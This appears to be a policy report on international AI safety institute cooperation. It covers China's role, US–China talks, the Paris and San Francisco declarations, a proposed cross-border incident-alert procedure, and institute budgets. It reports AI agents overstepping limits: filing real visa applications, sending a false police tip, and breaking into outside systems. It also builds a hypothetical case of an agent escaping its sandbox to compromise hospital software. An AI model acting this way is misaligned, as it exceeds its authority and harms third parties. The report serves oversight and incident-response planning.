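| Tests of public models | Tasks, settings, scores and logs | Each side must report honestly, but the other can repeat the test |

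Associate status has a partial precedent in the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where the hosts invited Chinese government representatives to some meetings but not others. As an associate in the three-tier scheme, China would have no vote, but members would still have to decide, document by document, what it could see.

Observer status would let members choose a particular Chinese institution. Adan and colleagues suggest Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Tsinghua's institute would suit a policy project, while the other two have experience with testing. CAICT has the closest links to the government, so it is a better route for official messages, but sharing unpublished methods with it is riskier.

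Chinese and foreign scientists already work together even though China is outside the network. Four Chinese authors contributed to *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper by international experts. In September 2024, Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan joined foreign experts in calling for institutions to prepare for AI emergencies. Such contact can show each side which tests the other takes seriously, but scientists cannot commit their governments to sending warnings.

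Comparing incident definitions requires the least trust, and China already has material to offer. TC260's guidelines sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Institutes could compare these with their own lists by classifying the same invented cases, such as an AI agent that escapes its test environment but is stopped by staff before it does any damage. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report defines an incident as an event that causes consequences such as injury or property loss, so this escape might not count, but a testing institute would want to hear about it. Officials who had discussed the case beforehand would know whether to expect a message if something similar happened.

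Tests of public models would produce more useful evidence. An American and a Chinese team could download the same two open-weight models, one from each country, and run them on the same public hacking puzzles. They would agree on the set-up beforehand and exchange complete logs. Hacking puzzles are a good choice because a model either finds the hidden text or does not, whereas the teams might disagree about whether a political answer is harmful. Neither side would have to reveal a private test or an unreleased model.

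If the two teams' scores differed, each could rerun the other's test. Either team could still hold back its best techniques, but the two sides would learn whether they could resolve a technical disagreement. They would need to know that before relying on each other's warnings.

### The US–China dialogue

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their negotiators discussed AI during economic and trade consultations shortly before Xi's September visit to Washington.

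During the visit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

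Neither quoted statement gives a role to CAISI or a Chinese testing body. Fudan University, citing Reuters, describes the two countries' trade negotiators as the main coordinators of AI talks after the May summit. One practical advantage is that these teams meet often. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt talks about safety, much as trade disputes delayed the technology deal between Britain and the United States.

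The dialogue may give institutes some work. On 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped the two countries would build a channel for notifying each other of risks and exchange standards for testing large models, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Trade negotiators could agree to such an exchange but would need technical staff to carry it out. CAISI and CAICT would be plausible choices, although neither government has announced them.

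Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The governments had also planned a round of the AI dialogue for November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

Even a working US-China channel would connect only those two governments. If China warned the United States about a fault in a Chinese open-weight model, the published terms would not require the United States to tell Britain or Japan. The British and Japanese institutes would need a separate agreement to receive that warning.

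### An agreement to protect AI supply chains

Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and its partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, a US State Department initiative begun in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things that AI depends on. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that nine governments had signed. The State Department lists ten: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

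The San Francisco Declaration does not name China, as Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out, but it covers economic coercion, supply disruptions and unauthorised technology transfers. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories want to protect both infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems, and sensitive technologies, including software, materials, manufacturing capabilities and knowledge. The governments also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure hubs, and security and resilience.

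A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected on 16 November, saying countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, according to Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain.

"Blockading" overstates what they have agreed so far. Guancha itself notes that the declaration contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding system of export restrictions against China. Washington alone took a stricter measure that week, announcing new limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November.

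Six of the ten signatories belong to the Network: the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Canada, France, Kenya and the EU did not sign on 15 November. The Financial Times expected the European Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to follow within days, but some EU governments worried that the rules were too broad and might limit Europe's freedom to regulate.

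None of the five groups is responsible for testing models, although the security and resilience group might take an interest in it. The declaration could affect institutes sooner through its definition of sensitive technologies, which includes knowledge that could give hostile actors a significant military or intelligence advantage. A security official could reasonably apply that definition to a technique for bringing out a model's hacking ability, but much less plausibly to a published set of puzzles or a shared list of incident types.

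The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect such technologies. Staff at a British or Japanese institute might refuse even a harmless exchange with CAICT if they could not tell whether it was allowed. Their governments could prevent this by stating in writing that the restrictions do not cover published benchmarks, incident definitions and tests of downloadable models.

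## The Paris Declaration and international incident alerts

The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, also known as the Paris Call, deals directly with the institutes' work. It came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, and was signed six days before a different group, made up of ten governments, signed the San Francisco Declaration on supply chains. The Paris signatories agreed to publish test findings in a common format and supported early warnings about serious incidents, but they did not write a procedure for sending those warnings.

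### Who signed

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text and lists nine governments and nine companies:

- Governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- Companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom from its list of endorsers but includes a tenth company, Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which probably explains the three additional governments in the other list but not the absence of Sakana AI. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include verification among the areas that need immediate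 results, while the Canadian version leaves it out. This makes little practical difference so far, because no version describes how verification would work.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Elon Musk's xAI is not on either list. Of the Network's ten members, only Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed.

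### What the signatories promised

The declaration mixes firm promises with statements that something would be valuable or deserves further thought.

| Subject | Promised | Qualified or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | To establish one, building on existing frameworks | No date and no body in charge |
| Test findings | To publish non-sensitive ones in a standard format | Who decides what is sensitive |
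| Shared public repository | To create one | It "could" hold test protocols, tools, risk assessments and results |
| Independent evaluation | Developers will support it | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | Developers will build mechanisms to stop their models, including during training and internal use | Covers only operations within the developer's control |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels | No minimum standard for the channels |
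| Incident alerts | A general commitment to reporting and early warning | Signatories "recognize the value" of common incident classes and timely sharing, and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |

The promise to share findings is the most useful for institutes that want to compare results, because a standard format would let them see immediately whether two scores came from the same set-up. But institutes would probably keep the findings their partners most want out of the repository. If the British institute found that an unreleased model could attack a power station, it would almost certainly treat the score as sensitive.

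The signatories want companies and governments to share information, both among themselves and with each other, about serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm, but they leave open whether this needs a new mechanism. They mention the Network only in connection with evaluation, so its members have no new role in sending warnings.

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak. The criticism is fair, since the text sets no penalties, deadlines or shared limits on risk. But a warning system could do some good without penalties, because a government that receives a warning has its own reasons to act on it.

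### From the September call to the Manchester Compact

The declaration cites an earlier statement, which appears in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed the statement when Finland published it on 21 September. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign.

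The September text goes further, calling for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious safety incidents, and discussions at the United Nations about a new institution. That institution would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The Paris text includes neither mandatory testing nor a new institution, probably because companies had to sign it, along with governments that had not supported the September call. Five governments signed both texts: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway.

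According to the Finnish and Dutch lists, every Network member except the United States and South Korea signed at least one of the two texts. Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission signed only the first, while France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed only the second.

Britain wants to go further in 2027, when it chairs the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that the British government hoped to bring international AI norms to the G20. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

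The compact could bring an alert procedure to the two countries whose absence matters most. But the G20 works by consensus, so a reluctant member could reduce the part on incidents to another promise to explore one. Britain would have a better chance of avoiding this if it could show the G20 a procedure that the Paris signatories had already tried.

### Three existing reporting rules

Governments can draw on existing reporting rules for this procedure. The EU and the United States have rules for how companies report to governments, and the International Health Regulations set out how governments report disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO).

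| | EU code of practice | US requirement of October 2026 | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports to whom | Developer to the EU AI Office | Developer to the federal government | Government to the WHO |
| First deadline | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | "Immediately" | 24 hours after the national assessment, which may take up to 48 hours for urgent events |
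| Follow-up | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Officials are designing the process | The WHO can ask a country to verify a report and expects a first reply within 24 hours |
| Warning to other countries | No automatic duty | None announced | The WHO passes on what other countries need to respond |

The code is voluntary, but the AI Act legally requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and the code sets deadlines for those reports.

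The American rule followed a disclosure by Anthropic, which had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the model, when the copy failed to load, found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October, and by the next day a White House task force had declared such reports mandatory. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force called this a national security obligation but did not specify any penalty.

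A few days later, NIST and two other US agencies published voluntary guidance that is more useful to foreign institutes, because it contains definitions they could borrow. In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaks through limits its operator had set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The definition excludes events in which an attacker tricked the agent. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

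Knowing whether an AI agent acted alone or on a criminal's instructions helps engineers find the cause, but it should not decide whether other countries receive a warning. A hospital in Osaka needs to disconnect an infected computer in either case.

The effect of a reporting deadline also depends on when it starts. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A strict deadline starting at detection would have removed only the delay between noticing the tip and telling the police. To detect such incidents sooner, developers would have to monitor their agents better.

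Existing rules can also miss serious events. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover incident reporting. Yet according to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. The brief recommends that reporting rules include near-misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

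### A procedure for alerts between countries

The EU and American rules stop once a government has the report. The health regulations cover the next step. Countries that wanted to join the two could begin with four questions, adapted from the ones that health officials use to decide whether to notify the WHO:

1. Did the event cause serious harm, or could it easily have done so?
2. Was the AI system's behaviour unusual or unexpected?
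3. Could the same thing happen in another country?
4. Would another government need to act soon?

Under the health regulations, two positive answers are enough to require notification. By the same rule, the visa applications would qualify even though they did no damage, because the behaviour was unexpected and the model could just as easily have found a British or Japanese form. The false police tip would be a harder case because its effects were local.

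Some threshold is necessary because incidents are common. The World Internet Conference cites data from the OECD's incident monitor showing that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. If those are yearly totals, a system without a threshold would have sent nearly 22 alerts a day in 2024, and officials would soon have stopped reading them.

Events that pass the test would fall into three classes. An urgent incident may still be causing harm abroad. A serious incident has caused harm or crossed into somebody else's systems, but staff have contained it. A near-miss has neither caused harm nor crossed into somebody else's systems. The British institute's August incident, in which agents in a cyber evaluation acted against real people, would have been at least serious. The following rules, with illustrative deadlines, would cover all three classes.

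| Step | Possible rule | Main model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's report | Within 2 hours of detection if urgent, 24 hours if serious, 15 days if a near-miss | EU code, with shorter deadlines |
| Contact point | One office in each country that answers day and night | Health regulations |
| Notice abroad | Within 2 hours of the developer's report if urgent, 24 hours if serious; near-misses in a monthly summary | Health regulations, with shorter deadlines |
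| Confirmation | The first notice may be unconfirmed if it is labelled as such; countries answer questions within 24 hours | Health regulations |
| Onward notice | Recipients may give protective advice to hospitals, power companies and others at once; everything else needs the sender's consent | Financial-intelligence units |
| Review | A report on the causes and repairs within 60 days of the end of the incident | EU code |

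The exception for protective advice provides the faster rule that is missing from an ordinary clause on confidential results. An urgent notice would list the affected software, the signs of an attack and the steps to take. It would leave out the developer's secrets and the details of the attack.

A country may find it difficult to choose its own contact point. In September 2026 a Dutch senator asked the government which Dutch and European bodies could detect, investigate and stop a dangerous autonomous AI system, and under which laws (Nicolaï (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï*). If a member of parliament has to ask this, officials in other countries are unlikely to know whom to call. A national cybersecurity agency is often a better choice than an AI safety institute, because it is more likely to have staff on duty at night. The institute could then advise the agency on the AI model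 involved.

Fast warnings will often be wrong. Suppose a contact point receives 200 reports a year, of which ten are urgent. Its first check catches nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 190. It would then send 28 urgent notices, 19 of them false alarms. Waiting for full confirmation would prevent most of these errors but delay the nine correct warnings. It is better to send the first notice clearly labelled as unconfirmed and correct it quickly if needed, provided that the recommended steps cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. Shutting down a power station would require stronger evidence than disconnecting an update server.

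### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose a French company is testing an agent. At 2 a.m. Paris time, the agent escapes from its test environment and breaks into the update server for hospital appointment software.

| Hour | What happens |
|---:|---|
| 0 | The agent places its own scripts on the server. Nobody notices. |
| 6 | The company detects strange traffic, stops the agent and saves its logs. The scripts continue to spread to hospitals. |
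| 8 | The company calls the French contact point. It reports the model's version, the affected program and what it does not yet know. |
| 9 | The officer on duty answers yes to all four questions and classifies the incident as urgent. |
| 10 | France sends an unconfirmed notice to every contact point, with advice to disconnect the program from its update server. |
| 13 | Japan finds the scripts in two hospitals and tells the others. |
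| 20 | The French institute repeats the break-in on an isolated copy of the server. France confirms the alert, and the program's maker releases a repair. |
| 34 | All contact points have reported whether their hospitals are affected. |
| Day 10 | The last hospital is clean. The company has 60 days to deliver its review. |

The notice goes out at noon in Paris, when it is 8 p.m. in Tokyo and 6 a.m. in Ottawa. A contact point open only during office hours would miss it in either city, and hospitals in Japan might then run the infected program for another night.

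Under the EU code alone, if the attack had seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, the company would have two days to report after learning of its model's role. Its first report could come as late as hour 54 and need only go to the AI Office. In the example, Japan hears 44 hours before that deadline.

Suppose the company is American. The federal government would still learn of the incident at hour 8, but the announced rule would not require it to tell Japan. If the developer were OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, it could call the Japanese contact point itself, because all three signed a declaration that supports sharing between companies and governments. Google made no such commitment in Paris. If no one warned Japan, the Japanese hospitals might be the first to notice. A good procedure would let any country that sees the effects start an alert, even if it does not know which model caused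 them.

If the developer were Chinese, Japan would have no agreed channel at all.

### Whether a crisis would make agreement easier

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that better summits or clearer principles can produce strong global rules. The United States has little reason to accept international limits on its own companies. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Other countries fear losing access to AI if they regulate it strictly.

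Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis could change this calculation. Leaders would have to decide quickly, and a veto would be harder to justify if doing nothing had already caused visible damage. But governments would have little time to draft rules or build institutions, so they would use what they already had. The researchers therefore want governments to prepare short agreements that they can adopt rapidly, including limits on unacceptable risks. They also want AI safety institutes to have formal crisis mandates with trigger conditions set in advance, tools to shut down or repair models, and direct lines between governments and between experts.

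They point to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster, which led to new international safety norms, and to the stricter bank rules that followed the 2007–08 financial crisis. Chernobyl is the closest precedent for alerts. The Soviet Union did not promptly warn its neighbours, and a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Within five months of the accident, governments had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. They could move that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before.

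The events of 2026 are a small test of the claim that officials in a hurry can use only what somebody has already prepared. After AI agents broke into outside companies over the summer, governments produced the September call, the American reporting requirement and the Paris Declaration in about seven weeks. All three contain little procedure, which fits the claim. But the incidents were much smaller than the crises in the paper, so they cannot show whether a disaster would persuade the United States and China to accept binding rules.

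A crisis could also make governments less willing to cooperate. In June 2026, the United States reacted to a security concern by cutting foreigners off from two Anthropic models. A larger scare might lead to a longer ban, which would deny foreign institutes access when they needed it most. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

### Hidden incidents and hasty rules

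A government may prefer to conceal an incident that would embarrass it, hurt one of its companies or reveal a secret military project. Honest reporting can hurt a country even when it has done nothing wrong. South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and many countries responded with travel bans. If a government reported a dangerous AI agent, other countries might similarly ban its companies' products.

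Suppose a government loses 2 points in sales and prestige if it reports an incident, and 6 points if it conceals the incident and others find out. If the chance of discovery is *p*, concealment leads to an average loss of 6*p*, which is smaller than the loss from reporting whenever *p* is below one third. Alerts from affected countries, protected whistleblowers and developers that report to several governments would all raise *p*. Other governments could also reduce the loss from reporting by promising not to ban a product on the basis of a notice alone, unless the danger was immediate.

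Companies face a similar choice because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report could also help someone sue or prosecute them. GovAI suggests pilot schemes that would give developers some legal protection for early, honest reports. This protection should cover the report but not the conduct behind it, or developers could escape responsibility for recklessness by reporting it quickly.

The other danger is that governments will adopt poor rules in a panic. They might define incidents too narrowly, around the most recent disaster, or give an agency emergency powers with no end date. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that crises do not reliably produce good governance. They recommend preparing, but a text written in advance may also misjudge the next crisis. An expiry date would help, since governments would have to review emergency measures after, say, six months.

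An alert procedure poses less of this risk than a ban or a shutdown power, because a notice lets each recipient decide what to do. It also has support among specialists. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank ways of making AI more secure. Information and incident sharing ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The sample is small, and some of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, though not obviously from a contact list for incident alerts.

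The nine governments could start with that list and then practise the hospital case on an ordinary weekday, without warning the duty officers. They would find out within a few hours whether anyone in Tokyo answered at 8 p.m., and whether the officer in Ottawa knew which hospitals to call.

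## What more money can and cannot do

Any joint procedure needs money, for example to pay a duty officer who answers the phone in the evening. But some obstacles to cooperation would remain however much governments spent, such as a developer forbidding an institute to share a result.

### What the institutes spend

Governments' figures cover different periods and tasks. The last column gives a rough measure of the staff each institute put into joint work.

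| Institute | Money | Period | Purpose | Credited authors, July 2025 joint test |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| UK AISI | £60m a year | April 2026 to March 2030 | Maintaining current operations | 11 |
| UK AISI, extra money | £120m in total | No period attached | Testing, research and technical standards | – |
| CAISI | $11m; $28m requested for the following year | October 2025 to September 2026 | Testing, standards and promoting American AI | Absent |
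| Canada | C$50m in total | 2024 to 2029 | The institute as a whole | 9 |
| Singapore | S$50m in total | Grant made in 2022 | Setting up the centre that became the institute | 12 |
| Kenya | Apparently none published | – | – | 4 |

The British plan comes from DSIT (2025), the science ministry that ran the institute at the time, which described its figures as a guide. The planned budget is slightly below the £66 million for 2025/26. A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the additional £120 million. If the institute spent this evenly over three years from April 2027, its budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) also reports £40 million, separate from the institute's money, for a new National Agentic Security Unit that will respond to AI systems that escape their controls.

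CAISI's budget is much smaller, but sources disagree about its size. Congress allowed it "up to $10,000,000" for fiscal year 2026, in text quoted by Federal Budget IQ. Members of the House of Representatives gave the same figure in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), as part of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $11 million and describes the request for $28 million. IFP, an American think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million. These figures may cover different things.

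At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, £60 million is about $80 million, or about seven times CAISI's $11 million. The gap in spending on tests is probably larger, because CAISI also does other work. NIST (2026) lists the spread of AI through the American economy and the adoption of American AI abroad among CAISI's focus areas.

The Canadian and Singaporean figures come from CFG's 2024 comparison and are a less reliable guide to current spending. Canada's figure averages C$10 million a year. CFG did not know how much of Singapore's grant was left.

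The British and American budget documents give no staff numbers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls CAISI "tiny". Adan and colleagues' 2026 study estimated the author counts in the table from the order of names on the joint report. These counts don't measure the institutes' total staff, but they show that a large budget does not automatically go into joint work. Singapore had one more author than Britain, and Australia, which brought in outside researchers, had 14.

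The Network has no published budget. In their 2024 proposal, Adan and colleagues wrote that the Network had not needed dedicated funding because national governments paid the staff who organised its meetings and projects. Britain has since become coordinator. In March 2026 a minister answering a House of Lords question about the British institute's resources and international partnerships confirmed the coordinating role but gave no sum for it (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The money therefore probably comes from the institute's general budget, where coordination has to compete with testing.

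### Four things a joint test needs

One claim is that extra funding is unlikely to solve the coordination problem, even if these figures make small budgets look like the cause of weak cooperation. Adan and colleagues (2026) make a narrower claim about Kenya's control gap, which they say more resources on the same terms would not close. Their claim does not cover confidential results or access to unreleased models, so the broader claim needs a separate argument.

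A joint test of an unreleased model needs four inputs:

- Permission: the developer and the governments involved let the institutes work together and exchange results.
- Access: the institutes receive the right version of the model, with enough time to test it.
- Method: they agree on the tasks, settings and scoring.
- Staff and computing: they have people to design the test and machines to run it.

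Money mainly buys the last of these. To see why that matters, measure each input by the number of joint tests it could support in a year. If every test needs all four, the number of tests equals the smallest input:

Joint tests = min(permission, access, method, staff and computing)

The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Permission | Access | Method | Staff and computing | Joint tests a year |
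|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Permission is scarce | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Governments double the staff | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Staff are scarce | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Governments double the staff | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| They double it again | 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The value of extra money depends on which input is scarcest, and this can differ between institutes and from year to year. Doubling the staff achieves nothing when permission is the scarcest input. If staff are scarcest, it doubles the number of tests, but a second doubling is wasted because the institutes can get access to only four models.

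### Can one input replace another?

The formula assumes that no input can make up for a shortage of another. In practice, some can:

- Staff time can make up for the lack of an agreed method. In the 2024 pilot, three institutes used different software and then worked together to find out why their scores differed.
- Skill can partly replace access. A tester who cannot get a version without safeguards can try to break through the safeguards of the public version, as British and American testers did with Claude in 2024.
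- Computing can replace a developer's permission if the model has open weights, although only after release.
- Trust can replace staff. If one institute accepts another's result, it does not need to run the test itself.

A different formula allows for this by multiplying the inputs and taking the fourth root:

Joint tests = (permission × access × method × staff and computing)^(1/4)

In the first row of the table, this gives (1 × 4 × 6 × 3)^(1/4), or about 2.9 tests. Doubling the staff raises it to about 3.5, an increase of 19 percent. Extra money therefore helps even when permission is scarce, but to double the number of tests by hiring alone, governments would need 16 times as many staff.

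The two formulas give the same result when an input falls to zero. Under an American export directive like the one in June 2026, the British institute could not test the model however much it spent. For ordinary shortages, the second formula is probably more realistic, because testers can often find a way around a missing tool or a short deadline. The first is more realistic for confidential results, because hiring more staff does not entitle an institute to a report that its partner has promised to keep secret.

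### Britain's lost access and Kenya's missing computers

The British institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, although it had plenty of capacity. According to DSIT's latest annual report, it has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In April it tested an earlier version of Mythos, which became the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, The Next Web reports. Comparable American organisations did receive Mythos 5.1, although CAISI's budget was about a seventh of the British institute's.

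The extra money probably does not explain why access returned either, because the White House had reportedly changed course almost two weeks before the Treasury announced the £120 million. The institute's reputation may have helped the minister who lobbied for access, but there is no public evidence of how much.

Money could solve only some of CAISI's problems. IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out the tasks on readiness for advanced AI that the government's AI Action Plan assigns it. A larger staff could test more models and answer partners faster. But ABC News reported in November that CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House. Foreign partners would gain little from a larger CAISI if political officials decided that it should not share its findings.

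The request for extra American money that Gates and Szakal describe would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats, which could help other institutes, but it would also promote American "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so CAISI might grow while NIST loses measurement scientists.

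Kenya's institute is the best example of one that money could help, because it has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but apparently no dedicated computing. Funding alone does not guarantee a larger role, however. Canada's institute has a five-year budget but no recorded model runs in the joint tests.

Overall, the claim is right about British access and about confidential results, but too pessimistic about the Network's ordinary work.

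### What extra money could buy

The case for funding is stronger than the first formula suggests, because money can also change the other inputs over time. The simplest example is a secretariat, whose staff could remind members to send overdue results, keep a register of tests and prepare agreements before a launch. None of this needs a larger testing programme. If six staff, with offices and travel, cost $1.5 million a year, that would be less than 2 percent of what Britain plans to spend on its own institute in 2026/27.

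Secure systems could make members more willing to share. In the sharing game from the beginning, each institute gained 3 points from its partner's results and lost 2 by sharing its own. If that loss is *c* and the chance that the exchange continues for another round is *p*, continued sharing is worth (3 − *c*)/(1 − *p*), while holding back brings 3 points once. Sharing is therefore at least as good when *p* ≥ *c*/3. If better security reduced the loss from 2 points to 1, the minimum chance needed would fall from two thirds to one third. The six Network members outside the Five Eyes would benefit most, because they cannot use that alliance's channels.

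Stable funding raises *p*, on the other side of the same inequality, because an institute has more reason to share if it expects its partner to exist next year. This favours long commitments, whatever their size. Britain has published plans to 2030, whereas Congress decides CAISI's money each year. A House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put CAISI into law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation would not guarantee the money, but a legal basis would make it harder for a new administration to close the office.

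Translation and human review cost little by comparison. The full multilingual test in February 2025 used 699 prompts per language on two models, which makes 1,398 answers per language. If a reviewer can mark 20 answers an hour, one language takes about 70 hours. Adding two reviewers in each of ten languages to catch more of the automated judge's mistakes would take about 1,400 hours, less than one person's full-time working year.

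Computing can also be affordable for poorer members. The cybersecurity part of the July 2025 test had 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each and a normal limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt reached that limit, testing one model would take almost 3 billion tokens and cost about $15,000 at an illustrative price of $5 per million. Tests of newer agents can run for much longer, and an institute needs staff who know how to run them, but a lack of computers should not keep a member out of every test.

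The terms on which an institute gets computing power can matter more than the amount. Adan and colleagues compared twelve African evaluation projects, most of them outside government. Only two controlled both their design and their resources, and the researchers rated only those two highly independent. One was Sunbird AI in Uganda, which used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours on powerful processors. The other was SAfriSenti, a South African language project that had no outside funding and relied on university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers.

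Other projects used free credits from technology companies, which could withdraw them. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests, so part of this pattern follows from the definition. Even so, a Kenyan institute that borrows Singapore's computers for three months cannot decide to test a new model in the fourth.

Expertise may do the most to change developers' behaviour. According to CFG, some companies said they chose to work with the UK AISI because it did the best work. Developers benefit when outside testers find a dangerous flaw that their own staff missed, because they can then repair it before release. Money helps an institute hire experts. CFG reports that within 81 days of its founding, the UK AISI had recruited staff with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies.

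This evidence is anecdotal and dates from 2024, before the US government began to restrict foreign access. Expertise can persuade a company that wants help, but it has much less effect on a government that regards foreign testing as a security risk.

### Larger budgets or a joint fund

Governments could spend more on cooperation either by giving each institute a larger budget, as Britain has done, or by paying into a joint fund that supports only work under agreed rules.

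Larger national budgets are easier to approve because each government keeps control of its money. But they may weaken cooperation. An institute that can test everything itself needs partners less, and ten institutes could each build the same cyber test. National budgets also do not help members whose governments cannot afford to spend more.

A joint fund can attach conditions. The table outlines a fund costing $5 million a year, about 6 percent of the British institute's planned budget for 2026/27. All amounts in the table are illustrative.

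| Use | Cost a year | Condition |
|---|---:|---|
| Secretariat | $1.5m | It publishes members' promises and unfinished tasks |
| Secure exchange system | $1m | Users accept the same rules on handling and onward sharing |
| Computing for members without their own | $1m | Recipients run tests themselves and share complete logs |
| Translation and human review | $0.5m | Native speakers help write the scoring guide |
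| Repeat tests | $1m | A second institute reruns the test and reports any difference |

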